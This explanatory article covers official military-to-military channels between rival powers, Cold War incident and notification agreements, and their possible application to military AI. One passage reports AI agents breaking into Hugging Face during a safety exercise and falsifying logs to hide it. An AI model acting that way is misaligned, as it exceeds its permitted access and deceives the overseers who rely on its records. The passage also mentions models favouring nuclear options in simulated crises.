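# Official military-to-military dialogue on AI between rival armed forces

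## What military-to-military channels are and why AI reached their agenda

A military-to-military channel is a standing arrangement through which the defense ministries or armed forces of two or more governments talk or send each other messages. Rivals keep such channels mainly to avoid accidents and misunderstandings, for instance when two warships meet at close range or when one side's exercise looks to the other like preparation for an attack. They can do this without trusting each other or agreeing on anything larger. The United States and the Soviet Union developed most types of these channels during the Cold War. Those that exist today, or did until recently, include channels between the United States and China, between the United States and Russia, between NATO and Russia, and among the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the P5: China, France, Russia, the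 United Kingdom and the United States).

Artificial intelligence has reached these channels mostly through national leaders. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed more broadly on human involvement in military decisions. There is little record of officers discussing AI with each other. When officers of the two armed forces met in May and November 2026, the Chinese accounts of their talks did not mention it.

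Many of the steps agreed through these channels are called confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and ease communication between rivals, so that neither side escalates by accident. Arms control goes further, and Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* defines it as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. A confidence-building measure such as a rule for how two ships pass each other takes no ships from either navy, so it is easier to accept than arms control but also easier to drop. Still, Lamberth and Scharre found that legal status has little to do with whether an arms control agreement holds, and that states comply mostly because they expect the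 other side to answer a violation in kind. If the same is true of confidence-building measures, their non-binding form may matter less than it seems.

Two other terms come up often. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, carry orders and authorize nuclear use. Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, means that neither side has a strong incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race, but governments use the term more loosely. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two presidents planned a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" at a meeting that also covered trade, drugs and telephone fraud.

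### What passes through each kind of channel

Leaders' statements carry political commitments. A sentence from a president gives officials permission to take up a subject, though presidents do not settle details such as how close two destroyers may sail. The Chinese military relies heavily on this permission in its public statements. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the navy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) presents a working-level meeting as a way to implement the "important consensus" of the two leaders.

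Rival militaries use policy talks to state intentions and raise complaints. The regular forum for Washington and Beijing is the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, between the Pentagon and the PLA's international cooperation office. In November 2023, a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman listed these talks among the suspended contacts that the two countries would resume, according to the South China Morning Post's *China confirms it is working with US to restore military communication channels*.

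Expert working groups handle procedures and drafts. The US–China Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, for example, exists to settle how the two militaries would contact each other in a crisis. It met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing a Pentagon statement, reports that participants discussed more crisis-management channels and ways to exchange information quickly. China's Foreign Ministry had announced on September 26 that the two governments would speed up and finish preparations for a memorandum on the subject.

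Conduct rules with regular reviews work differently because the officers have real encounters to discuss. Under the US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the two sides review how well their crews have followed agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They hold these talks twice a year, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай*, which cites Reuters. In November 2025 they discussed "typical cases" of encounters between their ships and aircraft. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November.

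Hotlines carry urgent messages between leaders, ministries or commanders, and the model is the Washington–Moscow link of 1963. Notifications are usually more routine. One side tells the other in advance about a missile launch or an exercise, so that nobody has to guess. Both depend on somebody being willing to answer. Beijing suspended its hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but UA.News reports that contacts through it remained limited.

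### Civilian and unofficial talks

The US–China dialogue on AI that began in September 2026 is civilian. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met to create it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also described a direct channel for the two sides to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

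Military and civilian business overlap. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, argued that word of any incident touching nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders, whichever office hears of it first. Bessent, a finance minister, announced the November understanding about military decisions.

Unofficial talks bring together scholars and retired officials, who speak for themselves and cannot commit their governments. Diplomats call these talks Track 2, and talks between serving officials Track 1. Track 2 talks took up AI early, and CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) dates the first expert discussions of its risks to 2014. The essay recounts conversations with retired Chinese military leaders, who saw the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as a bad-faith way around multilateral negotiations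 on autonomous weapons. American observers doubted that China's call for a ban was sincere, since it covered only weapons that cannot be recalled after launch and that kill indiscriminately. Such frankness is useful, but it doesn't show what serving officers have told each other.

### Three ways military AI could start or worsen a crisis

Both governments say the danger is real. A 2021 Chinese position paper, quoted in War on the Rocks, warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. In September 2026 China's defense minister, Dong Jun, told a Beijing forum that countries should hold security dialogues on AI, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*. Neither statement explains the mechanisms behind the danger, each of which requires something different from a channel.

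An autonomous system may act in a way its owner did not intend, and a rival that sees a shot or a network intrusion cannot tell from outside whether anybody ordered it. CNAS gives the example of weapons on high alert that mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. According to CNAS, nuclear command and control in both countries still required a human decision in 2022, but the shipboard defenses that might be used in a naval confrontation did not. No clash between rival navies is publicly known to have begun this way.

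A real case has already occurred with civilian AI. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a VOA report based on Reuters. If the target had been a Chinese government network, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American assurance that nobody gave the order. A military-to-military channel can deliver such an assurance within minutes, but it cannot make the assurance credible.

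**Faster systems leave commanders less time to decide.** *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a Chinese concept called "multidomain precision warfare". The PLA would attack the weak points that connect American forces, such as satellite links and supply systems, rather than destroy those forces ship by ship. Finding those points during a battle requires sensing and processing information at a speed that only computers can match. A commander who expects to lose communications within minutes has very little time to contact anyone and a reason to act early or let software act.

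The United States also wants speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched an "AI Acceleration Strategy" in January 2026, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* lists faster military decisions as a goal of the wider American effort. For now, this pressure extends only so far up the chain of command. In early 2024, Stokes expected China to hesitate before using AI for strategic or political decisions, because the technology was immature and Party leaders insist on tight control, above all over nuclear weapons. He also found little public evidence of specific AI systems in PLA service. The technology has advanced considerably since then.

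An AI tool used in attack warning or nuclear command might mislead commanders by inventing or distorting the intelligence behind a warning, or by pushing them toward escalation. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. Simulations don't show what a real commander would do with that advice.

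The closest real example involved ordinary military intelligence, not nuclear command systems. According to Ynet's report on a CNN investigation, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

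CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the intelligence report "almost started a war", as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also notes. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, it weakens the hope that "human control" is enough, because people made every decision in the chain but were working from a false report that looked like any other. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that US agencies had no single standard for checking what AI produces.

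### How to read a readout

Most of the public evidence about these channels comes from readouts, the summaries that governments publish after a meeting. Each side writes its own and chooses what to leave out. A point is fairly reliable if both readouts include it, but otherwise it is one government's claim.

The Chinese and American accounts of the Trump–Xi meeting on November 19, 2026 differ on military AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but didn't mention military decisions. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he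 described a narrower commitment, that there should be no "major military operation" without a human. The difference between his two statements is large, because a drone picking out a single truck is making a military decision but hardly conducting a major operation. The two accounts don't show whether Xi agreed to all of this and Beijing left it out, or Bessent turned a general remark about human control into a military promise.

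Vocabulary can also mislead. In September the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. Secondhand reports add errors. UA.News called the November session of the crisis working group its first, while Global Times, citing the Chinese Defense Ministry, called it the fourth.

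Governments also use readouts to restate their positions. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) quotes the Chinese summary of the May 2026 maritime talks, which reported "candid and constructive exchanges" but also denounced close-in American reconnaissance.

It does not mention AI, and neither does the Chinese account of the November round. Participants may still have discussed it. In Shanghai the officers agreed on topics for their 2027 working group, but the PLA Navy did not publish the list. The crisis working group discussed how to carry out the presidents' consensus, a phrase that may or may not cover what the presidents said about AI. It is fair to conclude only that nobody has publicly recorded AI as an item in these meetings.

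A joint text's silence on AI is slightly more informative, since the governments had to agree on the words. The P5 leaders' statement of January 2022, in the version printed in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, has a passage on preventing unauthorized or unintended nuclear use but doesn't mention AI. Neither does the text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. This second example needs some caution, since HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* cited the Guardian's observation that it was at first unclear whether the three leaders had issued the text together or China had released it alone.

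### The main channels as of November 2026

"None known" in the last column refers to the public record only.

| Channel | Parties | Level | Start | Status | AI on the public agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meetings and statements | US, China | Presidents | Lima statement, 2024 | Met November 19, 2026 | Yes |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | US, China | Defense policy officials | Mid-2000s | China announced resumption in 2023 | None in that announcement |
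| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | US, China | Naval and air officers | 1998 | Met May and November 2026 | None in the Chinese accounts |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | US, China | Pentagon director, PLA senior colonel | 2020 | Met November 2–3, 2026 | None known |
| Defense hotline | US, China | Ministers and commanders | 2008 | Agreement to restore it in 2023; limited use | Messages not public |
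| AI dialogue and incident channel (civilian) | US, China | Treasury secretary, vice premier | September 2026 | Channel in preparation | Yes, its whole subject |
| Hotline; Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | US, Russia | Leaders; duty officers | 1963; 1987 | Centers' role extended to cyber crises in 2013 | None known |
| Strategic stability talks | US, Russia | Diplomats and defense officials | 2021 (latest series) | Ended in 2022 | None in the launch statement |
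| NATO–Russia Council | NATO members, Russia | Ambassadors, military representatives | 2002 | NATO suspended practical cooperation in 2014 | None known |
| P5 process | China, France, Russia, UK, US | Mainly diplomats | 2009 | Leaders' joint statement in January 2022 | None in that statement |
| Nuclear-risk dialogue | China, Russia, US | Not announced | Announced November 19, 2026 | Planned | None in the declaration |

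## Cold War rules, notices and hotlines between Washington and Moscow

Between 1963 and 1989 Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, two systems of notices about nuclear weapons, a pair of offices to handle such notices, and two sets of rules for forces that met at close range. People who propose rules for military AI often point to these arrangements, though the officials who negotiated them were thinking of missiles and of crewed ships and aircraft. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the most fully documented, because many of the officers who ran it later described how it worked.

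### Messages about nuclear weapons

EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* attributes the hotline to the trouble the two governments had communicating during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Their representatives signed a memorandum in Geneva on June 20, 1963. It required each government to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a teletype (a machine that sends and prints typed text) at each end. The American military ran one terminal and Soviet civilians ran the other.

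The hotline carried written messages, although it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. The usual explanation is that a written message gives translators exact words to work from and gives a leader time to think before answering. The 1984 upgrade is consistent with this, because the two governments sped up the link but kept it written. According to the U.S. Department of State, the facsimile machines they added let leaders exchange messages much faster and send maps and charts.

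In his statement on the day of the signing, Kennedy (1963) called the link a first step toward reducing the risk of war by "accident or miscalculation". But neither side had a duty to send anything over it. That came with a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which a working group drafted alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Under the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, each side must tell the other about:

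- any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war;
- unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk;
- planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

Under the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, each side must tell the other immediately about any unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to nuclear war, and about unidentified objects or signs of interference detected by its missile warning systems. It must also give advance notice of planned missile launches that will extend beyond its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go mainly by hotline. If one of its own weapons is involved in an incident, a side must also try to make the weapon harmless. Each side maintains its own safeguards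 "as it deems necessary", so neither can inspect the other's, and each judges for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report. The State Department's narrative mentions no accident report from either government. That could mean that nothing serious enough happened, or that the messages are secret.

The 1971 agreement let each side choose its own route for less urgent messages. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, which became the fixed route for routine notices. In May 1988 they agreed that the centers would also pass on notices of every long-range missile launch.

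The earlier rules had left gaps, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the 1988 launch-notification agreement. The 1971 agreement covered only launches toward the other country. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required a side planning a launch over the ocean to warn ships and aircraft away from an area, but not to say what the hazard was. In 1982, President Ronald Reagan proposed that each side announce all its launches. Negotiators had drafted the procedure for a larger arms treaty when Washington suggested making it a separate agreement. The foreign ministers signed it on May 31, 1988, and it took effect the same day.

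Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a missile launch, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area, and the notice stays valid for four days. For a launch from a submarine, the notice need only name a quarter of an ocean or a particular sea. An officer who sees the missile rise can match it to a notice without learning where the submarine had been hiding. The notifying side also decides how large an impact area to declare. Under the Cold War agreements, each side repeatedly gave the other just enough information to avoid alarm while keeping its most valuable secrets.

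### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began operating far from home and challenging the US Navy on every ocean. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares, shone searchlights at them and maneuvered dangerously close, as the historian David Winkler recounts in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). The Soviets, in turn, complained especially of low passes by American jets, and Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy in the early 1970s, conceded that "it took two to play the game".

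On May 10, 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. The next day a second Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that Washington consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968, President Lyndon Johnson instead proposed talks. Moscow ignored the offer, even after a Soviet bomber making passes over an American carrier crashed the next month, killing the bomber's crew. It did not accept until November 1970.

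Winkler's paper gives several reasons for the change. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown and was vulnerable to American harassment. The Soviet Navy ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and a formal relationship with the US Navy would raise its standing. The navy was also worried about its own captains. At a reception in Leningrad in 1971, a Soviet officer told the American delegate Robert Congdon that the navy had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties, some of whom lacked the maturity or skill to handle them safely. He said this was one reason for inviting the Americans.

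Naval staffs negotiated the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept the talks out of political view, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed it in Moscow on May 25, 1972.

#### What crews may not do

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, lists the acts that the amended agreement bans:

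- simulating an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships or aircraft;
- launching objects or firing flares toward them in a way that endangers them;
- shining searchlights or other powerful lights at a ship's bridge or a cockpit;
- using lasers so as to injure people or damage equipment;
- deliberately interfering with their communications.

The agreement also requires ships to stay well clear of each other, avoid disrupting the other side's formations, and keep out of the way of a carrier that is launching or recovering aircraft. A ship spying on another may follow it but must not endanger it. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out these rules article by article. A 1973 protocol extended protection to merchant ships. The agreement applies only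 outside territorial seas, and it covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

"Well clear" does not specify a distance. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused. According to Winkler's paper, US naval intelligence argued that it would lose more from fixed distances than the Soviets would, since they could already walk aboard American ships during hundreds of open port visits. American negotiators also feared setting a precedent for the law of the sea. Several of them later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal had probably been sincere.

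#### Signals and the yearly review

In 1974, the two navies adopted a signal code to supplement the rules. A captain first sends a group indicating that the message uses this code, then a short signal by flag, flashing light or radio. "UY1 – 120" means that the ship is preparing to launch or recover aircraft on a course of 120 degrees, and "RT9 – 6" means that it will cross behind the other ship at 600 meters. Ships can also use the code to warn of a steering failure or to propose practicing the code together. The receiving ship signals whether it has understood.

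An American crew reports a suspected violation by message at once, and the Navy can quickly raise it with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. The instruction forbids officers to call this a diplomatic protest. Within 15 working days, the crew sends a detailed report with a timeline, charts and, if possible, video. American crews must also write a detailed report when the Russians accuse them of a violation.

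The two navies discuss these reports at a yearly meeting held away from the press. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute quotes Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two of these meetings in the mid-1980s. He heard a Soviet admiral admit that a Soviet pilot had broken the agreement and promise to punish the pilot. Schoette called this unheard of in arms control talks.

### Did incidents fall because of the agreement?

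Figures on incidents are scarce. Pedrozo, citing the retired US admiral Eric McVadon, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement took effect. He doesn't say what counted as an incident, and other counts are very different. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's later book, Bogart writes that Winkler lists about 250 hostile encounters. Even if all of them happened between 1945 and 1972, that would be fewer than ten a year. McVadon's total must include many minor events that Winkler left out.

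The timing also makes the agreement's effect hard to judge. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, found that dangerous encounters at sea dropped markedly in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, before there was any agreement. Washington's complaints were one of several causes. Encounters rose again in 1970, when the Soviets held a worldwide exercise with more than 200 ships. A comparison that starts from a bad year will show a fall even if the new rules do little.

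Redden and Saunders also identify three reasons why both governments wanted restraint by 1972. They feared that a collision could escalate, perhaps to nuclear war. Each now had spy ships and aircraft operating near the other's forces, so each could retaliate for harassment. Relations were also improving generally. All three reasons would have made captains more careful even without a signed agreement, but the agreement defined what they should do to be careful.

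The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang is more skeptical. Working from American records of the negotiation, Zhang argues that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in a way that suited its other plans, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. The quarrel over fixed distances supports part of this argument, because the Americans rejected a stricter safety rule partly to avoid hampering their spying.

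Evidence about particular practices is more convincing than the totals. In 1983 John Lehman, Reagan's Navy secretary, told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, his officers raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets also complained about the way American planes joined up with their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedure. Lehman's account appears in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022). He had no obvious reason to flatter Moscow. The agreement probably reduced harassment, but it doesn't explain the whole drop from 100 to 40.

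### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar forum for confrontations on land and in territorial waters, where the 1972 rules didn't apply. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships passing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. A joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989 and used the Incidents at Sea Agreement as its model. Crowe and the chief of the Soviet General Staff signed the resulting agreement in Moscow on June 12, 1989, and it took effect the following January.

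The agreement covers four activities: entering the other side's territory by mistake or in distress, using lasers dangerously, hampering operations in an agreed "Special Caution Area", and interfering dangerously with command and control networks. A 1970 incident shows why the first was worth including. A small plane carrying an American general strayed from Turkey into Soviet Armenia in a storm. Moscow held the passengers and crew for almost three weeks, and the Soviet press compared the flight to that of the U-2 spy plane shot down a decade earlier.

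The top American officer passes information about such events to Moscow through the Russian defense attaché, and a Joint Military Commission reviews them. Much less is known about how well this has worked than about the naval reviews. The Soviet Union broke up less than two years after the agreement took effect, but Russia took over the Soviet obligations. In 2008, the US Navy was still instructing its commanders to follow the agreement.

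### Political crises

The Incidents at Sea Agreement got its first serious test in 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo writes that no serious incident occurred between the two navies and partly credits the agreement.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came closer to stopping the reviews. In April 1980, four months after the invasion, Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in a week against the *Harlan County*, an American ship watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets might then call the agreement broken and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed so that the Americans could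 seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. Winkler reports that the Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a civilian airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007. Soviet ships then obstructed the American search for the wreckage, but stopped when warned that they were violating the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who had attended many of the annual reviews, told the historian David Winkler that at the next one, in May 1984, the Soviets discussed their conduct openly and did everything possible to save the agreement.

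These accounts suggest that the agreement lasted because it gave the Soviets prestige and the Americans a place to bring complaints, neither of which they could get elsewhere. Officers met privately to discuss particular maneuvers, so they could admit a fault without conceding anything about Afghanistan. An Air University review of Winkler's book argues that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as in spite of it. However, most of this testimony comes from Americans who took part in the process and valued it, and Winkler worked on the agreement as a naval reservist.

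The agreement's later record is weaker. Reviews were sometimes several years apart, according to a 2017 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, although the two navies did meet that July in Newport, Rhode Island. By then Congress had restricted military cooperation with Russia over its actions in Ukraine, and Russian pilots were again flying dangerously close to American ships and aircraft. In February 2017 an attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. In November a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. The agreement was still in force, but some Russian pilots were not following it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Winkler accepted that governments might have grounds to leave such agreements, but argued that they had been written for exactly this kind of tension. Twelve NATO members, including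 the United States, had signed one with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network.

Leaders also used the hotline in various conflicts, as EBSCO notes, but whether a message changed anyone's decision is harder to establish. The best sign that the launch notices worked is that negotiators repeated the duty to give them in the 1991 START I treaty and added technical details about each test flight.

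### Could the same rules work for AI?

One view is that the Cold War precedent fails because an agreement about AI would have to regulate something that neither side can see. Someone on deck can film a gun turning toward a ship, and the US Navy's instruction calls clear video by far the most convincing evidence of a violation. It recommends including part of one's own ship in the picture for perspective. But video cannot show which program is steering an uncrewed boat, or whether its owner changed that program the night before.

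Proposals for an agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft depend on the argument that rules can govern what a platform does, whatever controls it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement already worked this way. Soviet officers worried about the inexperience of young captains, which the Americans couldn't see, and the two navies dealt with it through rules about where ships may go and where they may point their guns. If an uncrewed boat aims a missile launcher at a destroyer, the act is just as visible as if a crewed boat had done it. This is a good argument for encounters at sea and in the air, but the old system also relied on people in ways that don't all apply to autonomous craft.

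The signals should be the easiest part to keep for uncrewed ships, because each has one fixed meaning and an agreed reply, which suits a computer better than conversation by radio. The 2008 list has no signal for a ship with nobody aboard, but the two navies could add one. They would also have to decide who is responsible for such a ship, since the 1972 rules place their duties on the commanders of ships and aircraft.

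"Well clear" is harder to program, because a captain can use judgment but a programmer has to choose a distance, and the two countries' programmers may choose different ones. This makes the old Soviet demand for fixed distances look more sensible. The U.S. Naval Institute article made a related case for crewed aircraft in 2017, arguing that radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure and that a fixed limit would help a captain judge whether a low pass is a threat. The American objections about intelligence and the law of the sea would remain. One side could also abuse a known limit by programming a drone to circle just outside it all day.

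Reviews would also be somewhat less effective. A Soviet admiral could promise to punish a pilot, but the equivalent for a drone is a promise to fix software that the other side cannot inspect. The other side could still watch whether the behavior stopped, which is all Lehman had relied on. But an update can change how a whole fleet behaves overnight, so a year without incidents is weaker evidence about the next year than it was when crews learned their habits slowly. If many craft share a fault, they may also repeat a dangerous maneuver many times before anyone has called the attaché.

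These Cold War arrangements do not cover AI used inside headquarters. The two navies' 1972 agreement left out submerged submarines, and software that analyzes intelligence or missile warnings is at least as hard to observe. In 2026 a chatbot error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, and outsiders could see no sign of the error until the operation was under way.

The 1971 accident agreement is a closer model for such systems because it requires each side to report an event whatever its cause. Each side would have to report interference with its missile warning system whether software or a human saboteur was responsible. The 1989 agreement also covers dangerous interference with command networks, but a victim who cannot trace an intrusion has nobody to complain to. The 1971 duty, however, applies only once someone notices something unidentified or unexplained. If an AI system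 wrongly but confidently identifies a satellite launch as an attack, the officers relying on it may see nothing unexplained to report.

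## Who sits across the table, and where

In the Cold War naval reviews, American admirals met Soviet admirals who also ran fleets. American and Chinese defense officials are harder to match because posts with similar titles carry different powers.

In Washington, orders pass from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commanders of American forces around the world. A secretary who promises that ships will keep their distance can therefore order them to do so. China's defense minister can't give such orders, because command lies with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi chairs. The minister receives visitors, attends conferences and speaks for the armed forces abroad, and Business Standard describes the current one, Dong Jun, as China's "top military diplomat". Defense ministers normally sit on the commission, but Dong does not,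 according to NPR's *China gives suspended death sentences to 2 ex-defense ministers* (2026). He is therefore further from its decisions than his predecessors were.

Other senior posts don't match either. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff advises the president but commands no forces, whereas China's Joint Staff Department is part of the commission and helps it run operations. The admiral who commands US forces in the Pacific must deal with several Chinese theater commanders, each responsible for one stretch of coast or border.

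### The argument over Austin's phone calls

After Lloyd Austin became US secretary of defense in January 2021, the Biden administration could not agree on whether he should call Wei Fenghe, then China's defense minister, or General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. An American official quoted in The Express Tribune described an internal debate in which the argument for Xu was that he had more influence with Xi Jinping.

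AFP's *Bad connections* (2021) cites a Financial Times report, which nobody had denied by late May, that the Pentagon asked for talks with Xu three times and Beijing refused each time. A Chinese military source in Chan's *China rejected Lloyd Austin's phone calls* said the requests had offended the defense ministry. Xu and Wei both reported to Xi, the source said, but by protocol Austin's counterpart was Wei, and Austin's predecessors James Mattis and Mark Esper had understood this. *Accusation of China rebuffing military talks with US 'aims to shift blame'* (Guo and Liu, 2021), an article in the state-run Global Times, cited Chinese experts who accused Washington of asking for "unequal talks" and then blaming China for refusing.

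Both governments had a reasonable case. Xu was the closer match in the chain of command, since he and Austin each stood one step below their head of state. But Austin's counterpart by title was China's defense minister. Xu also sat on the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, and a foreign cabinet member could not expect to reach him on request.

In May 2021 Austin turned down a meeting with Wei in Singapore so he could keep pressing for Xu, according to The Diplomat (2022), which cites the Financial Times. He finally spoke to Wei by telephone in April 2022. Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that it was the first direct contact between the two countries' defense chiefs since August 2020. They met in Singapore in June 2022. According to the Pentagon's account in Garamone's *Austin Meets With Chinese Counterpart in Singapore*, Wei had asked for the meeting, it ran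 almost an hour instead of the planned 30 minutes, and the two men spent most of it on Taiwan.

Washington gave way on rank after a gap of about 20 months. Protocol probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a government that doesn't want to talk can usually find a protocol objection. Chinese scholars told Chan that most government and military communication had nearly stopped after a bitter meeting of senior diplomats in Alaska in March 2021.

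### Counterparts who disappear

Wei left office in 2023. His successor, Li Shangfu, had spent much of his career in missiles and procurement, and the United States had imposed travel and financial sanctions on him over purchases of Russian weapons. Lifting the sanctions would have looked like a concession to get a meeting, but keeping them gave Beijing a reason to call any meeting unequal. We can't easily tell how much the sanctions mattered, because Li served only a few months before he vanished from public view. Beijing removed him in October 2023. On May 7, 2026, a military court gave both former ministers death sentences with a two-year reprieve, Wei for taking bribes and Li for taking and offering them. NPR notes that Chinese courts often commute such sentences to life in prison.

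The commission itself has lost most of its members. Asia Society's *What China's New Central Military Commission Tells Us About Xi's Military Strategy* lists the six men whom Xi chose to serve under him in October 2022. Five have since fallen:

- Li Shangfu lost his post in October 2023, and the party expelled him in 2024.
- Miao Hua, who ran political work in the armed forces, came under suspension in 2024 and lost his seat in June 2025.
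- He Weidong, a vice chairman, dropped out of sight in March 2025. The party expelled him that October, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*.
- Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, came under investigation on January 24, 2026. The party expelled both in September, as Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* recounts.

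Zhang Youxia and Liu lost their titles in stages because China has two military commissions, a party body and a state body with less political weight. The legislature removed them from the state commission on August 28, 2026, seven months after the Defense Ministry announced the investigation, according to ABC Color's *China formaliza la salida de dos altos mandos del órgano dirigente militar* (2026). Liu was the nearest Chinese equivalent to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs. During those seven months he still held a title but could hardly have taken a call from his US counterpart.

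Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain. He joined the Politburo in October 2026 and is its only military member, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* An American secretary following the reasoning that led Austin to ask for Xu should now ask for Zhang Shengmin. But he made his career as a political officer and specializes in investigating other officers for corruption, so he would be an odd choice to discuss how long a ship's crew has to overrule an automated defense system.

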